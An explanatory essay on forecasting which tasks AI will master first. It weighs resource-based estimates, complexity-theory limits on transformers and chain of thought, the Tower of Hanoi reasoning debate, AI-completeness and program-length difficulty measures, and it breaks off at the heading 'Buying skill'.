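In 2012 the economist Robin Hanson asked AI experts how far their fields had come towards human ability in the previous 20 years, and extrapolated from their answers that human-level AI was at least a century away. In 1999 the inventor Ray Kurzweil estimated that the brain performs about 10¹⁶ operations a second and worked out when computers that fast would be affordable. He predicted human-level AI in 2029.

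Simple extrapolation from low scores is unreliable because the same scores can fit very different trends. Suppose a model scores 1% on a benchmark and the next one scores 2%. If scores rise by a point with each model, it will take another 48 models to reach 50%. If the odds of success double each time, it will take about six. A run of zeros is even less informative, because AI might master the task next year or never. METR could draw its trend back to 2019 only because it had included tasks short enough for GPT-2.

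To reason from resources, Erdil uses the human brain, which shows that its own resources are enough for any cognitive task people do. He lists four things that should be sufficient to build a neural network for such a task:

1. enough computing power to run it, about 10¹⁵ operations a second;
2. enough computation to train it, about 10²⁴ operations, or 30 years at that speed;
3. a learning method as good as the brain's, which must be much smaller than 100 megabytes because the genome has to contain it, and which an evolutionary search could find with much less than 10⁴⁵ operations;
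4. as much training data as a person gets in a lifetime.

Erdil thought developers already had enough computing power and data for most tasks. Training runs had passed 10²⁴ operations about two years earlier. He saw the learning method as the remaining obstacle, and he had argued in his essay on Moravec's paradox that the brain's method is still better.

He then estimated the chance of finding it by 2030. The upper limit of 10⁴⁵ operations comes from physics, which limits how much useful computation evolution could have done. Erdil guessed that people had so far spent between 10²⁶ and 10³⁰ operations on AI, and that the total would grow a thousandfold by the end of the decade. He knew nothing about how much the search would really need, so he treated every tenfold increase between the current total and the limit as equally likely to be the one that succeeds. Starting from 10³⁰, there are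 15 such steps, and a thousandfold increase covers three of them:

3 / (45 − 30) = 20%.

Starting from 10²⁶ gives 3/19, or 16%. Erdil halved the 20% to 10% to allow for mistakes in his reasoning. He then argued that the true chance should be significantly higher, because engineers can make up for a worse learning method with more computation.

This result comes almost entirely from assuming that each tenfold increase in operations is equally likely to succeed. If instead each additional operation were equally likely to succeed, the chance by 2030 would be about one in a trillion, since 10³³ operations are a trillionth of 10⁴⁵. If the search needed at most 10³⁶ operations, the original assumption would give 50%. The facts about the brain don't support any one of these figures over the others. Counting in tenfold steps is a reasonable way to express ignorance about a very large number, but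 the resulting 20% doesn't measure how difficult the problem is.

The estimate also does little to predict which tasks AI will master first. Two of the four conditions, the computing power to run a network and to train it, are the same whether the task is proving theorems or folding laundry. The other two, how much data developers can get and how good the brain's own learning method is, vary by task. Developers can count their data, but Erdil relies on his evolutionary argument to judge the brain's learning method, which is why he expected AI to master scientific reasoning before skilled movement.

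## What does computational complexity theory say about AI's limits?

Erdil could only guess how long the search for a better learning method would take, but for some well-defined problems, computer scientists can calculate how much work a solution needs. Their field, computational complexity theory, studies how the time, memory or other resources needed to solve a problem grow as the problem gets bigger. Some people use its results to argue that AI will never do certain tasks well.

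### A day of errands

In the travelling salesman problem, someone has to visit several shops and return home by the shortest possible route. A computer could solve it by measuring every route. There are about 3.6 million orders in which to visit ten shops, so a computer that measures a billion routes a second would need four thousandths of a second. It would need 22 minutes for 15 shops, 77 years for 20 and about 490 million years for 25.

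A huge number of possible answers doesn't by itself make a problem hard. Two hundred books can be shelved in far more orders than there are atoms in the visible universe, but a person can alphabetise them in an afternoon. Finding the shortest route around *n* shops also doesn't require trying every order. A method from 1962 builds up the best partial routes and reuses them, which takes roughly *n*² × 2^*n* steps. At a billion steps a second, that takes less than half a second for 20 shops but about 130,000 years for 60.

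Aaronson (2011), in *Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity*, explains that computer scientists generally call a method efficient if its running time grows no faster than a polynomial, such as *n*², and inefficient if it grows exponentially, like 2^*n*. When the input size *n* is 100, *n*² is 10,000 and 2^*n* has 31 digits, so a faster computer hardly helps an exponential method.

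The class **P** contains the problems that a computer can solve in polynomial time, such as alphabetising. The class **NP** contains the problems whose solutions a computer can check in polynomial time. Checking that a proposed route is shorter than 30 kilometres takes only a few additions, even if finding it took years. A problem is **NP-hard** if it is at least as hard as every problem in NP, so a fast method for it would provide a fast method for all of them.

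Computer scientists prove that a problem is NP-hard with a reduction, a fast way to turn a problem already known to be NP-hard into the new one. Suppose an airline wants to know whether a plane can visit each of its 50 cities once and return to the start, using only existing routes. This problem is known to be NP-hard. Suppose also that the distance between two cities is 1 if a route connects them and 2 if not. A round trip of length 50 through all the cities then exists only if the plane can make the tour. Anyone who could quickly find the shortest round trip could therefore quickly answer the airline's question, so finding the shortest round trip, known as the travelling salesman problem, is also NP-hard.

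Nobody has found a polynomial-time method for any NP-hard problem or proved that none exists. Nearly all experts assume that P and NP are different, and a proof either way would win a Millennium Prize. Complexity classes also describe the worst case, so a method counts as slow for 60 shops if it is slow for the hardest arrangement of them, even if it is fast for all the others.

### Are everyday problems out of reach?

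The online essay *Many Common Problems are NP-Hard, and Why that Matters for AI* argues that scheduling meetings, seating wedding guests and packing a suitcase will stay hard even for a superintelligence. The investment firm Pebblebed goes further in *"Intelligence" is not a technical term. Hardness is*. It expects hard problems to limit AI in every direction, just as they limit people, and considers this a reason to worry less about AI's dangers.

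Complexity theory places only a narrow limit on AI. If P ≠ NP, no method can solve *every* instance of an NP-hard problem *exactly* in time that grows only polynomially with the size of the problem. Gwern Branwen's essay *Complexity no Bar to AI* lists ways to avoid this limit. A method can settle for a nearly perfect answer, exploit regularities in the instances that actually occur, or change the problem. For example, finding the shortest route through a set of cities is NP-hard, but computers have done it for as many as 85,900 cities. By 2007, they had also found a route through 1,904,711 places around the world that was within 0.0474% of the shortest possible length, a difference equivalent to about five seconds on a three-hour trip.

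As a commenter on *Many Common Problems are NP-Hard* pointed out, a language model only has to recognise the type of problem and run a program written to solve it, rather than do the search itself.

Approximation isn't always easy, though. In the airline example, suppose the distance between unconnected cities is a million instead of 2. The shortest round trip then has length 50 if the tour exists and more than a million if it doesn't. A method that came within a factor of 1,000 of the best answer would reveal whether the tour exists, so finding even a very rough answer is NP-hard. Ordinary maps avoid this problem because a detour through a third city is never shorter than the direct route. For such maps, a method from the 1970s guarantees a route at most 50% longer than the best.

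Mathematics is a good test of whether NP-hardness predicts what AI will find difficult. In 1956 the logician Kurt Gödel asked how quickly a machine could determine whether a statement has a proof of at most *n* symbols. Aaronson explains that this problem is NP-complete (both NP-hard and in NP). Checking every string of 1,000 binary symbols as a possible proof would take longer than the stars will last. Ranking tasks by NP-hardness would have put theorem-proving among the last for AI to master, but AI has improved at research mathematics faster than at almost anything else. Mathematicians work on statements that seem to have an understandable proof, and these may be far easier to prove than the worst case.

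Branwen adds that complexity classes don't measure how fast a particular solver is. People and machines can face the same exponential growth and still perform very differently. For example, Go generalized to boards of any size is NP-hard, meaning it is at least as hard as every problem in NP, but AI has beaten the best human players on the standard board for years. NP-hardness limits both people and machines, so a forecaster can't use it to predict which will win.

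### Codes that stay unbroken

Cryptography provides the strongest case for a practical limit on AI, because its designers choose problems for their difficulty. A computer can multiply two *n*-digit primes in about *n*² steps, but recovering the primes from the product takes far longer with any known method for ordinary computers. Aaronson notes that most encryption on the internet relies on this difference. The designers pick large primes at random, so an attacker can't count on getting an easy instance, and a nearly correct prime is useless.

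This limit is still a conjecture, because nobody has proved that factoring is hard, and a large enough quantum computer could do it quickly. But many clever people have tried to refute the conjecture, with money at stake, without success.

*10 quick takes about AGI* argues that complexity theory has no practical bearing on AI's abilities. Its author agrees in the comments that even a superintelligence probably couldn't break some codes, but doubts that this would protect anyone. Branwen likewise points out that spy agencies usually get around encryption by stealing keys, tampering with computers or exploiting badly written software. A forecaster could therefore predict that AI will learn to steal keys before it learns to break a well-designed cipher.

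A few limits on every intelligence require no conjecture, but even these depend on which operations are allowed. Suppose someone alphabetises 200 books by comparing two titles at a time. In the worst case, each comparison rules out at most half of the remaining orders, so no person or machine can be sure of finishing with fewer than 1,246 comparisons. This limit doesn't apply to someone who first sorts the books into 26 piles by initial letter, who may finish sooner.

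Nobody has proved a complexity limit on holding a conversation. Aaronson imagines a table that lists a suitable reply to every possible conversation of up to 10²⁰ bits. The table would be far too big for the universe, but it is finite, so conversation is computable in principle. It is feasible in practice only if a much smaller program can do the same job. Aaronson wrote in 2011 that even if none could, mathematicians had little hope of proving it. Language models now hold long conversations with modest resources.

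### Computing in a fixed number of rounds

Other theorems concern the transformer, the kind of neural network behind nearly all current language models. A transformer turns each word or piece of a word into a list of numbers and passes these lists through a stack of layers. In each layer, a mechanism called attention combines the numbers at each position with those at other positions, for all positions at once. A longer text adds positions but not layers, so the number of successive rounds of computation stays the same.

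Theorists study what such a machine can compute by comparing it with a circuit, a network of gates that each turn some zeros and ones into a single zero or one. The circuit's depth is the longest chain of gates from input to output. **TC0** is the class of problems that circuits can solve when their depth stays fixed as the input grows and the number of gates grows only polynomially. The gates may compute "and", "or", "not" and "majority", which gives 1 if more than half of its inputs are 1.

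Merrill and Sabharwal (2022), in *The Parallelism Tradeoff*, proved that a transformer that answers without intermediate steps can solve only problems in TC0. Such proofs work because a circuit of fixed depth can do the arithmetic of one layer, including the averaging that attention needs, and stacking a fixed number of these circuits produces another circuit of fixed depth. Merrill and Sabharwal assumed that the transformer's numbers have limited precision, but Chiang (2024), in *Transformers in Uniform TC0*, showed that the result holds at precisions far higher than those used in practice.

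Transformers can be trained on enormous amounts of text because thousands of processors can work on a text's words at the same time. Merrill and Sabharwal suggest that the same property limits how many steps transformers can carry out in sequence, and that any design as easy to run in parallel will have similar limits.

### Five cups and a ball

TC0 includes more problems than its definition suggests. For example, a shallow circuit can work out whether a light is on after someone has pressed its switch many times. The circuit doesn't have to follow the presses in order. If the light was off at first, it only has to count them and check whether the total is odd.

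When you follow a ball hidden under one of several cups, the order of the swaps matters, so counting them doesn't help. Suppose there are five cups in a row and the ball starts in position 3. Someone swaps the cups in positions 1 and 3, then 3 and 5, then 2 and 4, then 1 and 4. The ball moves to position 1, stays there for two swaps and ends in position 4.

Merrill, Petty and Sabharwal (2024), in *The Illusion of State in State-Space Models*, explain that this task, with a list of swaps of any length, is among the hardest problems in a class called NC1. Circuits for NC1 have gates with at most two inputs, and their depth may grow with the logarithm of the input's length. Every problem in NC1 reduces to this task, so if a TC0 circuit could follow the ball through every list of swaps, TC0 and NC1 would be the same class. Most theorists think they are different, but nobody has proved it. According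 to Kolaitis and Sengupta (2026), in *On the Expressive Power of Transformers*, nobody has even shown that TC0 is smaller than P.

Merrill and colleagues translate the swaps into less artificial tasks, which involve moves on a chessboard, lines of Python code and people trading coins. If a model can't follow five cups through arbitrarily long lists of swaps, it can't reliably do these tasks either. With three or four cups, the rearrangements have a simpler structure that a shallow circuit can exploit. *MET-Bench* (2025) tests models on the street version of the game, which has three cups, so this theorem could not explain a failure there.

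Merrill and colleagues also trained small networks on a closely related task, combining rearrangements of five objects. A recurrent network, which reads one item at a time and carries its state forward, learned the task with a single layer. Transformers with a fixed number of layers did not, and neither did state-space models, a newer design that resembles a recurrent network but is easier to run in parallel. After a small change to its design, a state-space model also learned the task with one layer.

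These limits apply only to inputs above a certain length, which can be very long. For example, a computer can combine the first swap with the second, the third with the fourth and so on, all at the same time, and then combine the results in pairs. After ten such rounds, it has combined 1,024 swaps.

In *A Little Depth Goes a Long Way* (2025), Merrill and Sabharwal calculate what this means for a similar problem, deciding whether a path connects two points in a network. A suitable transformer with *d* layers can solve it for networks of up to 2^((*d* − 20)/2) points, which is 1,024 points for 40 layers and about a billion for 80. So the theorem doesn't rule out a deep transformer answering at once for any network a person is likely to type in. In practice, models do worse. *Transformers Provably Learn Algorithmic Solutions for Graph Connectivity* (2025) cites experiments in which leading models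 were almost perfect on small networks, and others in which transformers had more trouble learning the task as the networks grew.

### Writing down where the ball is

A model with a chain of thought can write the ball's position after each swap: 1, 1, 1, 4. A shallow circuit can easily compute each position from the previous one and the next swap. The model then reads what it has written and runs through all its layers again, so for ten thousand swaps it runs through them ten thousand times instead of once.

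Merrill and Sabharwal (2023), in *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought*, worked out how much a transformer gains from writing out a given number of steps. The table assumes the usual conjectures about complexity classes are true.

| Written steps for an input of length *n* | Steps if *n* = 1,000 | What a transformer can do |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | only problems in TC0 |
| About log₂ *n* | 10 | at most slightly more |
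| About *n* | 1,000 | follow the five cups |
| About *n*² | 1,000,000 | decide whether one-way streets lead from one place to another |
| Any polynomial in *n* | no single figure | exactly the problems in P |

Theorists prove results like the last one by showing that a transformer can imitate a Turing machine, a simple model of a computer that reads and writes symbols on a long tape. The tape doesn't fit inside the transformer, so the transformer reconstructs the part it needs from its own written steps. As Kolaitis and Sengupta describe it, the transformer adds up the machine's past movements to find its current position on the tape, then finds the last time the machine was there and reads off what the machine wrote.

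In *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2024) show that a transformer that writes out *T* intermediate steps can solve any problem that a circuit with *T* gates can solve. In their experiments, writing out steps greatly improved accuracy on tasks such as working out the result of successive rearrangements, especially for transformers with few layers.

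Merrill and Sabharwal's construction uses an idealised form of attention, and they warn that running a large transformer a polynomial number of times probably takes too much computation to be practical. Even with a chain of thought of polynomial length, a transformer can solve only problems in P. So if P ≠ NP, finding the best route for every possible set of errands remains as hard for a reasoning model as for any other program.

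### What training fails to find

The positive results prove only that suitable settings for a network's parameters exist, and training may never find them. *How Far Can Transformers Reason?* (Abbe, Bengio and colleagues, 2024) studies this difference between what a network can compute and what it can learn.

In one parity problem, ten positions in a string of 100 zeros and ones are secretly chosen, and the task is to say whether the number of ones in those positions is odd. A small transformer can represent the solution, because the answer is easy to compute once the positions are known. But a learner has to find the positions from examples, and there are about 17 trillion ways to choose ten of 100. Training works by small improvements, and a learner that has found only some of the positions, even nine of them, still does no better than a coin toss, because the missing ones can reverse the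 answer.

Abbe and colleagues measure this obstacle by a task's "globality degree". This is the smallest number of input positions someone must look at to learn anything useful about the answer, given that they already know how often each symbol occurs but not where. The degree is ten for the secret parity problem and zero for the parity of the whole string, because there the counts alone are enough. Abbe and colleagues conjecture that an ordinary transformer, starting from random parameters, can efficiently learn to beat guessing only if the degree stays constant as the input grows. They call this limit the globality barrier.

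They tested the idea by giving a model 2*n* points that form either one large ring or two rings of *n* points, and asking whether a path connects two chosen points. Any *n* − 1 of the links look the same in both cases, so a few links give no hint of which case it is. A transformer with 10 million parameters failed to learn the task for rings of seven points, even after training on about 51 million new examples. The training needed grew roughly exponentially with *n*. Abbe and colleagues also proved that training fails for a variant of the task with three rings, under certain technical assumptions.

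Letting a model write out intermediate steps doesn't remove the barrier unless the model is taught which steps to write. When Abbe and colleagues trained transformers on useful intermediate steps, the models could learn tasks that had been out of reach. In the best format, each step depended only on the original question and the previous step, as in the list of the ball's positions. After training on parity problems with up to 30 bits, models could solve problems with 50 to 55.

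It is hard to say how far the barrier limits commercial models, because they learn from millions of solutions written by people, which often include useful intermediate steps. To apply the barrier to a task, a forecaster would have to know both how the task is structured and which steps the training text contains.

### Long multiplication

Experiments on language models have led to stronger claims than the theorems support. In *Faith and Fate* (2023), Dziri, Lu and colleagues tested models on multiplication, logic puzzles and an optimisation problem, because each can be broken into a known number of small steps. GPT-4 multiplied two three-digit numbers correctly 59% of the time and two four-digit numbers 4% of the time. They also trained GPT-3 on about 1.8 million multiplications, after which it was nearly perfect at the sizes in its training data but failed at larger ones. They concluded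 that the models were matching fragments of calculations they had seen, rather than learning a general method.

The buildup of small errors over many steps, their other explanation, accounts for only part of the drop. Multiplying three-digit numbers takes nine small products, and multiplying four-digit numbers takes 16. GPT-4 scored 59% on the three-digit problems. If it had made independent errors at the same rate in each product, it would have scored about 39% on the four-digit problems, almost ten times its actual score.

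TC0 doesn't explain the drop either. A shallow circuit can multiply numbers of any length, so a suitable transformer could do it without writing out intermediate steps. The drop came from what GPT-4 had learned. These results are now out of date, and any model that can run a program can multiply as well as a calculator.

### The Tower of Hanoi

In June 2025, Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple revived the argument with *The Illusion of Thinking*. They tested reasoning models such as Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1 on four puzzles of increasing size. One was the Tower of Hanoi, in which a player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one at a time, without placing a larger disk on a smaller one. The shortest solution for *n* disks takes 2^*n* − 1 moves, or 31 for five disks and 1,023 for ten. A program checked every move, and each model had 25 attempts at each size.

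On small puzzles, models without a chain of thought did about as well as the reasoning models, or better. The reasoning models did better on medium ones. On larger ones, every model's accuracy fell to zero. As the puzzles approached that size, the reasoning models began to write less, although they had room to write more. Giving them the solution method in the instructions didn't help. Many readers took this as evidence that the models don't really reason.

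In the best-known reply, *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* (2025), Alex Lawsen, writing with an AI model, objected to how the models had been scored. The river-crossing puzzle, in which pairs of people must cross in a small boat under certain rules, has no solution with six or more pairs and a boat for three, so the models were marked as failing puzzles that nobody can solve. With enough disks, the full list of moves for the Tower of Hanoi is longer than a model can write. When Lawsen asked instead for a short program that would print the moves, the models could write it for 15 disks.

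The objection about the river crossing is decisive, but the one about length is weaker. If each move takes about ten words or pieces of words, a solution for 13 disks needs some 82,000, more than the 64,000 that most of the models could write. But the models were already failing at around eight to ten disks, and a solution for eight needs only about 2,600. Spanish researchers repeated both puzzles in *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (2025). Models had no trouble with solvable river crossings, even with more than 100 pairs, but they still stumbled at around eight disks even when they could give the moves a few at a time.

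The Apple results also don't fit the idea that the number of steps determines difficulty. Claude 3.7 Sonnet could produce the 31 moves for five disks almost perfectly but failed a river crossing that needs 11. The crossing was solvable because it had only three pairs. Apple's researchers suspected that the model had seen fewer examples of river crossings in training.

In November 2025, *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, by Meyerson and colleagues, reported solving the 20-disk Tower of Hanoi, which takes 1,048,575 moves. The researchers used a small model weaker than the ones Apple had tested. They asked it for one move at a time, discarded answers that looked faulty and let several copies vote on each move. The instructions included the method, so the result is about reliable execution rather than planning. Still, the puzzle sizes at which models failed in Apple's tests don't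 show what AI systems can do in 2026. A system that can run code needs only a few lines to print all the moves.

### From theorems to forecasts

The theorems about transformers therefore rule out abilities only for a fixed design used in a fixed way. Developers have got around the limits by letting the model write down its steps, giving it a tool or changing the network. A forecaster predicting that a task will stay hard has to rule out all three, and no theorem does that except under conditions as strict as those of cryptography.

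Most tasks that people argue about lack the defined size and clear standard for a correct answer that complexity theory needs. In route planning, the size, *n*, is the number of stops, and the correct answer is the shortest route. Nobody knows what *n* would be for selling software or making a legal argument. Even when a task has a defined size, employers rarely need perfect answers to the worst cases. The theory therefore can't predict whether AI will master laundry, surgery or theorem-proving first.

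Complexity theory can sometimes rank two versions of the same task by how demanding they are. Tracking five cups through a long list of swaps should be harder for a transformer that must answer immediately than for one that can write out intermediate steps. Printing every move of the Tower of Hanoi with 20 disks must take more output than writing a program that prints them. These predictions help engineers decide how to use a model. In their 2022 paper, Merrill and Sabharwal list planning and several kinds of logical reasoning among the problems that transformers cannot solve perfectly at every size, but they note that their proof does not cover a model that can read its own earlier output. Two years later, OpenAI released o1, which reasons that way.

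## What would a theory of task difficulty for AI need?

Complexity theory is an example of a working theory of difficulty, although forecasters can't use it to predict whether AI will master laundry or surgery first. Computer scientists can often prove that a problem nobody has tried to program is at least as hard as hundreds of others. Nobody can do this for the skills of AI systems. In *How Feasible Is the Rapid Development of Artificial Superintelligence?*, Sotala wrote that he would ideally have started from a precise theory of how cognitive capabilities are acquired, but that AI research had not yet produced one.

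He turned to research on human experts instead. In 1992, James Shanteau compared professions and found that weather forecasters, chess masters and test pilots performed well, while stock brokers, clinical psychologists and court judges performed badly. Shanteau attributed much of the difference to feedback. A weather forecaster makes the same kind of prediction every day and soon learns whether it was right. His explanation anticipated the verifiability rule by more than thirty years. Like the other lists of features, it doesn't assign weights to the features.

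### The parts of a working theory

Complexity theory has six parts that make its comparisons possible. The table shows whether each has a counterpart when the task is writing a good legal brief, the document in which a lawyer argues a case to a court.

| Part | Finding the shortest route | Writing a good legal brief |
|---|---|---|
| Formally stated problem | distances go in, the shortest round trip comes out | a case file goes in, but lawyers disagree about which brief is best |
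| Machine model | the Turing machine, unchanged since 1936 | a trained model that its developer replaces every year |
| Counted resource | steps of computation | perhaps training examples, computation or hours of expert grading |
| Reductions | the airline's question becomes a route problem | nobody knows how much training turns one skill into another |
| Complete problems | a fast method would solve everything in NP | no agreed example |
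| Results that survive a change of machine | a problem in P on one ordinary computer is in P on the others | a new model may find the tasks hard in a different order |

Complexity theorists classify problems in a way that doesn't depend on the computer by measuring coarsely. A very simple computer may need the square of the number of steps a better one takes, so a method that takes *n*² steps on the better computer takes *n*⁴ on the simple one. Both are polynomials, so the problem stays in P. A theory of AI difficulty might have to be just as coarse. If a new model can cut the training data a task needs to a tenth, a theory meant to hold for later models should compare only tasks whose data needs differ by much more than a factor of ten.

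Even people who try to be rigorous run into trouble when the problem isn't formally stated. In *Taxonomizing Arguments for Language Model Skepticism*, Guerzhoy (2026) translated well-known arguments that language models are inherently limited into the terms of computer science. Human-level use of language might be impossible for any computer, possible but far too slow, impossible to learn from a feasible amount of data, beyond what a language model's network can represent, or not a computation at all. Surprisingly many of the arguments are about learning from data. One is LeCun's view that models need an internal model of the world. A large enough network could probably represent a world model, so the doubt is whether it can learn one from text.

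Guerzhoy also discusses a 2024 paper by van Rooij and colleagues that claimed to prove human-level AI unlearnable in practice. He argues that they proved only that some functions are unlearnable even though a computer can easily generate examples of them. To show that human language is one of those functions, they would have needed a formal definition of human-level language, which nobody has.

Someone could set an arbitrary standard for success at writing legal briefs. For example, ten judges could compare an AI system's briefs with those of experienced lawyers on a random sample of last year's cases, without knowing who wrote which. The system would succeed if the judges preferred its brief at least half the time. The task would then have inputs, outputs and a score. Using judges from another country might make the task easier or harder, but forecasters could at least agree on what they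 were predicting.

### If a system masters A, what does B cost?

Reductions would help forecasters most, because they connect tasks to one another. For trained models, the natural version would measure how much extra data or supervision a system that has mastered task A needs to master task B.

Suppose a developer needs 50,000 graded examples to teach a model to write good briefs in contract disputes, and the same number to teach it patent briefs from scratch. Once the model has mastered contract briefs, though, it needs only 400 more examples to master patent briefs. These numbers are invented, but similar real measurements would support a forecast that models will master patent briefs soon after contract briefs, because a developer with enough examples to teach the first skill would need less than 1% more to teach the second.

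The number of examples needed could be very different in the other direction. A model that had mastered patents might need 3,000 examples to learn contracts, perhaps because contract disputes are more varied. Ordinary reductions can also be easier in one direction than the other. Anyone who can find the shortest route can alphabetise a list by treating the words as points along a line, but nobody knows how to use alphabetising to find shortest routes quickly.

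Reductions are harder to apply to trained models for two reasons. In complexity theory, reductions can be chained, so if A makes B easy and B makes C easy, then A makes C easy. But a neural network can lose an old skill while it learns a new one. A model that learns patents and then tax law may get worse at contracts, so a chain of tasks may take more training than the sum of its steps. The second reason matters more for forecasting. Computer scientists can prove a reduction to a problem that nobody can solve, but a developer can measure how much more training B takes after A only with a model that has already mastered A.

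### Problems thought to need all of intelligence

The oldest attempt at a theory borrowed from the idea of NP-complete problems. In the 1980s the researcher Fanya Montalvo coined the term "AI-complete", which people used for problems whose solution would require or produce human-level intelligence. Cognitive Medium's *What if we had oracles for common machine learning problems?* describes the idea as a search for a class of problems whose solution would let people build a genuinely intelligent machine as a by-product.

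Yampolskiy's *AI-Complete, AI-Hard, or AI-Easy* collects early lists of problems considered AI-complete. The 1991 edition of the Jargon File, a dictionary of programmers' slang, listed human-level vision and the ability to understand and speak a language as well as a human. Stuart Shapiro's 1992 encyclopedia of AI listed language understanding, vision, problem-solving, and knowledge representation and reasoning. Other researchers proposed machine translation, foreign policy, and dreaming.

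Models translate well and hold long conversations but still count objects in pictures less accurately than people do. If these problems were all AI-complete, AI would master them at about the same time, along with everything else people can do. The label could still apply to perfect versions of each problem, in which AI matches people in every respect, but forecasters mostly want to know about the imperfect versions that arrive first.

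The early lists deserve some credit. Shapiro included language because understanding it requires encyclopedic knowledge. The models that finally mastered conversation did acquire such knowledge, along with abilities in programming, medicine and law. Language was connected to many more abilities than most single skills are, though not to all of them.

In 2012 Yampolskiy tried to formalize the label "AI-complete". He imagined a "human oracle", a function that can answer any question that at least one person could answer. An **AI problem** is one that this oracle can solve. An AI problem is **AI-complete** if a fast program can convert every other AI problem into it. A problem is **AI-hard** if a fast program can convert an AI-complete problem into it, whether or not people can solve it.

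His first AI-complete problem is the Turing test, in which a machine has to answer a judge's typed questions as a person would. It is complete because the judge can type in any problem the oracle can solve and read the answer. Other problems can then be shown to be AI-complete by reducing the Turing test to them. Question answering qualifies because a machine that answers at a human level, and remembers the conversation, can also pass the Turing test. Chess doesn't qualify because a board can't encode an arbitrary question.

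This proof works because the Turing test includes every other problem by definition, so it comes close to proving only that doing everything is hard. The proof also depends on what the judge expects. The oracle can answer whatever the best expert can, but a machine can pass for an ordinary person by saying that it doesn't know how to prove a theorem.

Programming shows that the label "AI-hard" does little to predict the order in which AI will master tasks. Yampolskiy gave programming that label because someone could ask for a program that passes the Turing test, and he noted that no software could yet program outside strictly restricted domains. Nine years later AI could write simple Python functions, making programming one of the first survey milestones it reached. His classification covered all of programming, including requests that no person can fulfil, just as NP-hardness concerns the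 worst case.

The definition also leaves out tasks that people can't do, such as predicting a protein's shape, even when AI does them well. According to Alignment Forum's *AI Complete*, people mostly use "AI-complete" to say that a problem is very hard, despite attempts to formalise the term.

One earlier definition relied more openly on expert opinion. In a 2003 paper on CAPTCHAs, the puzzles that websites use to keep out automated programs, Luis von Ahn and colleagues called an AI problem hard if no current program could solve it with a given accuracy in a given time and AI researchers agreed that such a program would be hard to find. The accuracy and time limits are useful, but a theory of difficulty was supposed to replace expert opinion.

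### A person inside the computer

*Towards a theory of AI completeness* (Shahaf and Amir, 2007) proposes a more informative model, a Turing machine that can pass a question to a person and continue with the answer. The model measures a problem's difficulty by both the work left to the person and the work done by the computer. Eyal Amir, of the University of Illinois, describes the aim as relating AI's fundamental problems to each other, after researchers had mostly tackled them in isolation.

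If the judge in a Turing test makes 20 remarks, a person who remembers the conversation throughout reads 20 remarks. If the person forgets everything between replies, the computer has to resend the judge's earlier remarks each time, and the person reads 1 + 2 + … + 20 = 210. The person's work grows in proportion to the length of the conversation with memory, and to the square of the length without it. In other versions of the model, the person is right only with some probability, or works better for a reward.

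Shahaf and Amir also used reductions, one of which leads to a prediction about the order in which AI will master tasks. Suppose a system understands speech as well as a person does. Anyone could then get it to answer written questions by adding a program that reads text aloud, and such programs take little computation. AI therefore can't master spoken questions long before written ones. This forecast is modest, but unlike most of the rules people use, it follows from an argument about the tasks themselves.

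The model isn't a theory of difficulty because it doesn't describe how the person arrives at an answer. Explaining a joke and checking a proof can each count as one question, so we can't tell from the count which a machine would learn sooner. The model is better suited to organising work between people and programs. Crouser, Hescott and Chang (2014) used a similar model for that purpose in *Toward complexity measures for systems involving human computation*, comparing existing systems that rely on human workers for part of a computation.

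### Program length plus running time

Researchers have also studied how long it would take to find a program that does the task, starting from nothing. This work goes back to a 1973 paper by Leonid Levin, which presented his discovery of NP-completeness, made independently of researchers in the West. The paper also contained a theorem about searching for solutions, which attracted much less attention.

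Suppose someone can recognise a correct answer but has no idea how to produce one. Levin's method runs every possible program side by side and gives shorter programs more time. Each extra bit of length halves a program's share. A program of *L* bits that needs *t* steps therefore finishes after roughly 2^*L* × *t* steps in total. The binary logarithm of that number is

Levin's measure = *L* + log₂ *t*.

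A 20-bit program that runs for about 1,000 steps scores 20 + 10 = 30. A 10-bit program that runs for about a million steps also scores 10 + 20 = 30, and either would take about a billion steps to find. Adding a bit to the program increases the search time as much as doubling the program's running time does.

Hernández-Orallo (2015), in *Universal Psychometrics Tasks*, used this idea to define difficulty for tasks of every kind, including tests for animals. In his terms, an agent's policy is the program it follows. A policy is acceptable if its average score on the task, on a scale from 0 to 1, is at least 1 − ε, where ε is the tolerance. The task's difficulty depends on the minimum resources that an acceptable policy needs, measured as the policy's length plus the logarithm of its running time. *Cognitive Tasks and Difficulty* (2017), a chapter in his later book, stresses that this definition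 requires looking at the policies instead of the task. A task with a long description may have a very short solution.

Hernández-Orallo's main example is a test that researchers have given to dolphins, sea lions and many other animals. The animal sees two panels, each with up to 16 dots of varying sizes, and has to choose the one with fewer dots. A program that counts the dots would be right every time, but he also tried a policy that never counts. It picks random points on each panel, works out what fraction of them land on a dot, and chooses the panel with the smaller fraction.

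| Random points per panel | Correct choices |
|---|---|
| 1 | 57.5% |
| 10 | 74.6% |
| 50 | 84.95% |
| 100 | 86.75% |

Many animal studies treat 80% accuracy as success. An agent can meet that standard by sampling 50 points, without counting. If the standard were 95%, sampling more points would probably not help, because a few large dots can darken a panel more than many small ones. The agent would then need a different kind of program. A small change in the required level of mastery can therefore cause a jump in difficulty, and a forecaster who leaves the level vague can't know whether the forecast is about the easier or the harder version of the task.

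A theory of task difficulty for AI would need to separate two things that people often call difficulty: how hard a skill such as addition is to acquire, and how hard a particular problem is for someone who has the skill. For someone who can add, 234 + 998 is harder than 3 + 2. Most benchmarks measure how well a trained model solves particular problems, but forecasting which tasks AI will master first requires knowing how hard each skill is to acquire.

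It also explains why a task needs many different instances. If the two panels never changed, the policy "choose the left one" would be perfect, and its length would not measure how hard counting is. Deciding whether a famous conjecture is true raises the same problem, because the task has only one instance. The shortest policy is to print "yes" or "no", whichever is right.

The measure fails as a guide to current AI because developers don't search blindly. The largest training runs passed 10²⁴ operations some years ago. That is about 2⁸⁰, so Levin's search with the same computation could have found a program of at most 80 bits, or ten characters of ordinary text. No ten-character program in an ordinary programming language can write a legal brief. Neural networks learn faster because slightly better attempts get slightly better scores, which the training program uses to adjust the network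 in the right direction. Levin's measure fits problems without such feedback, like finding the secret positions in a parity problem.

Hernández-Orallo allows for hints, but they make his measure harder to apply. In one of his tasks, an agent must produce a long text and is shown the correct text after each attempt. The simplest policy is then "remember what you saw and repeat it", which is much shorter than the text. Similarly, the simplest policy for writing legal briefs may be a general learning program, if the task comes with enough past briefs to learn from. The difficulty of writing briefs then depends on how many past briefs the developer has.

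### Buying skill

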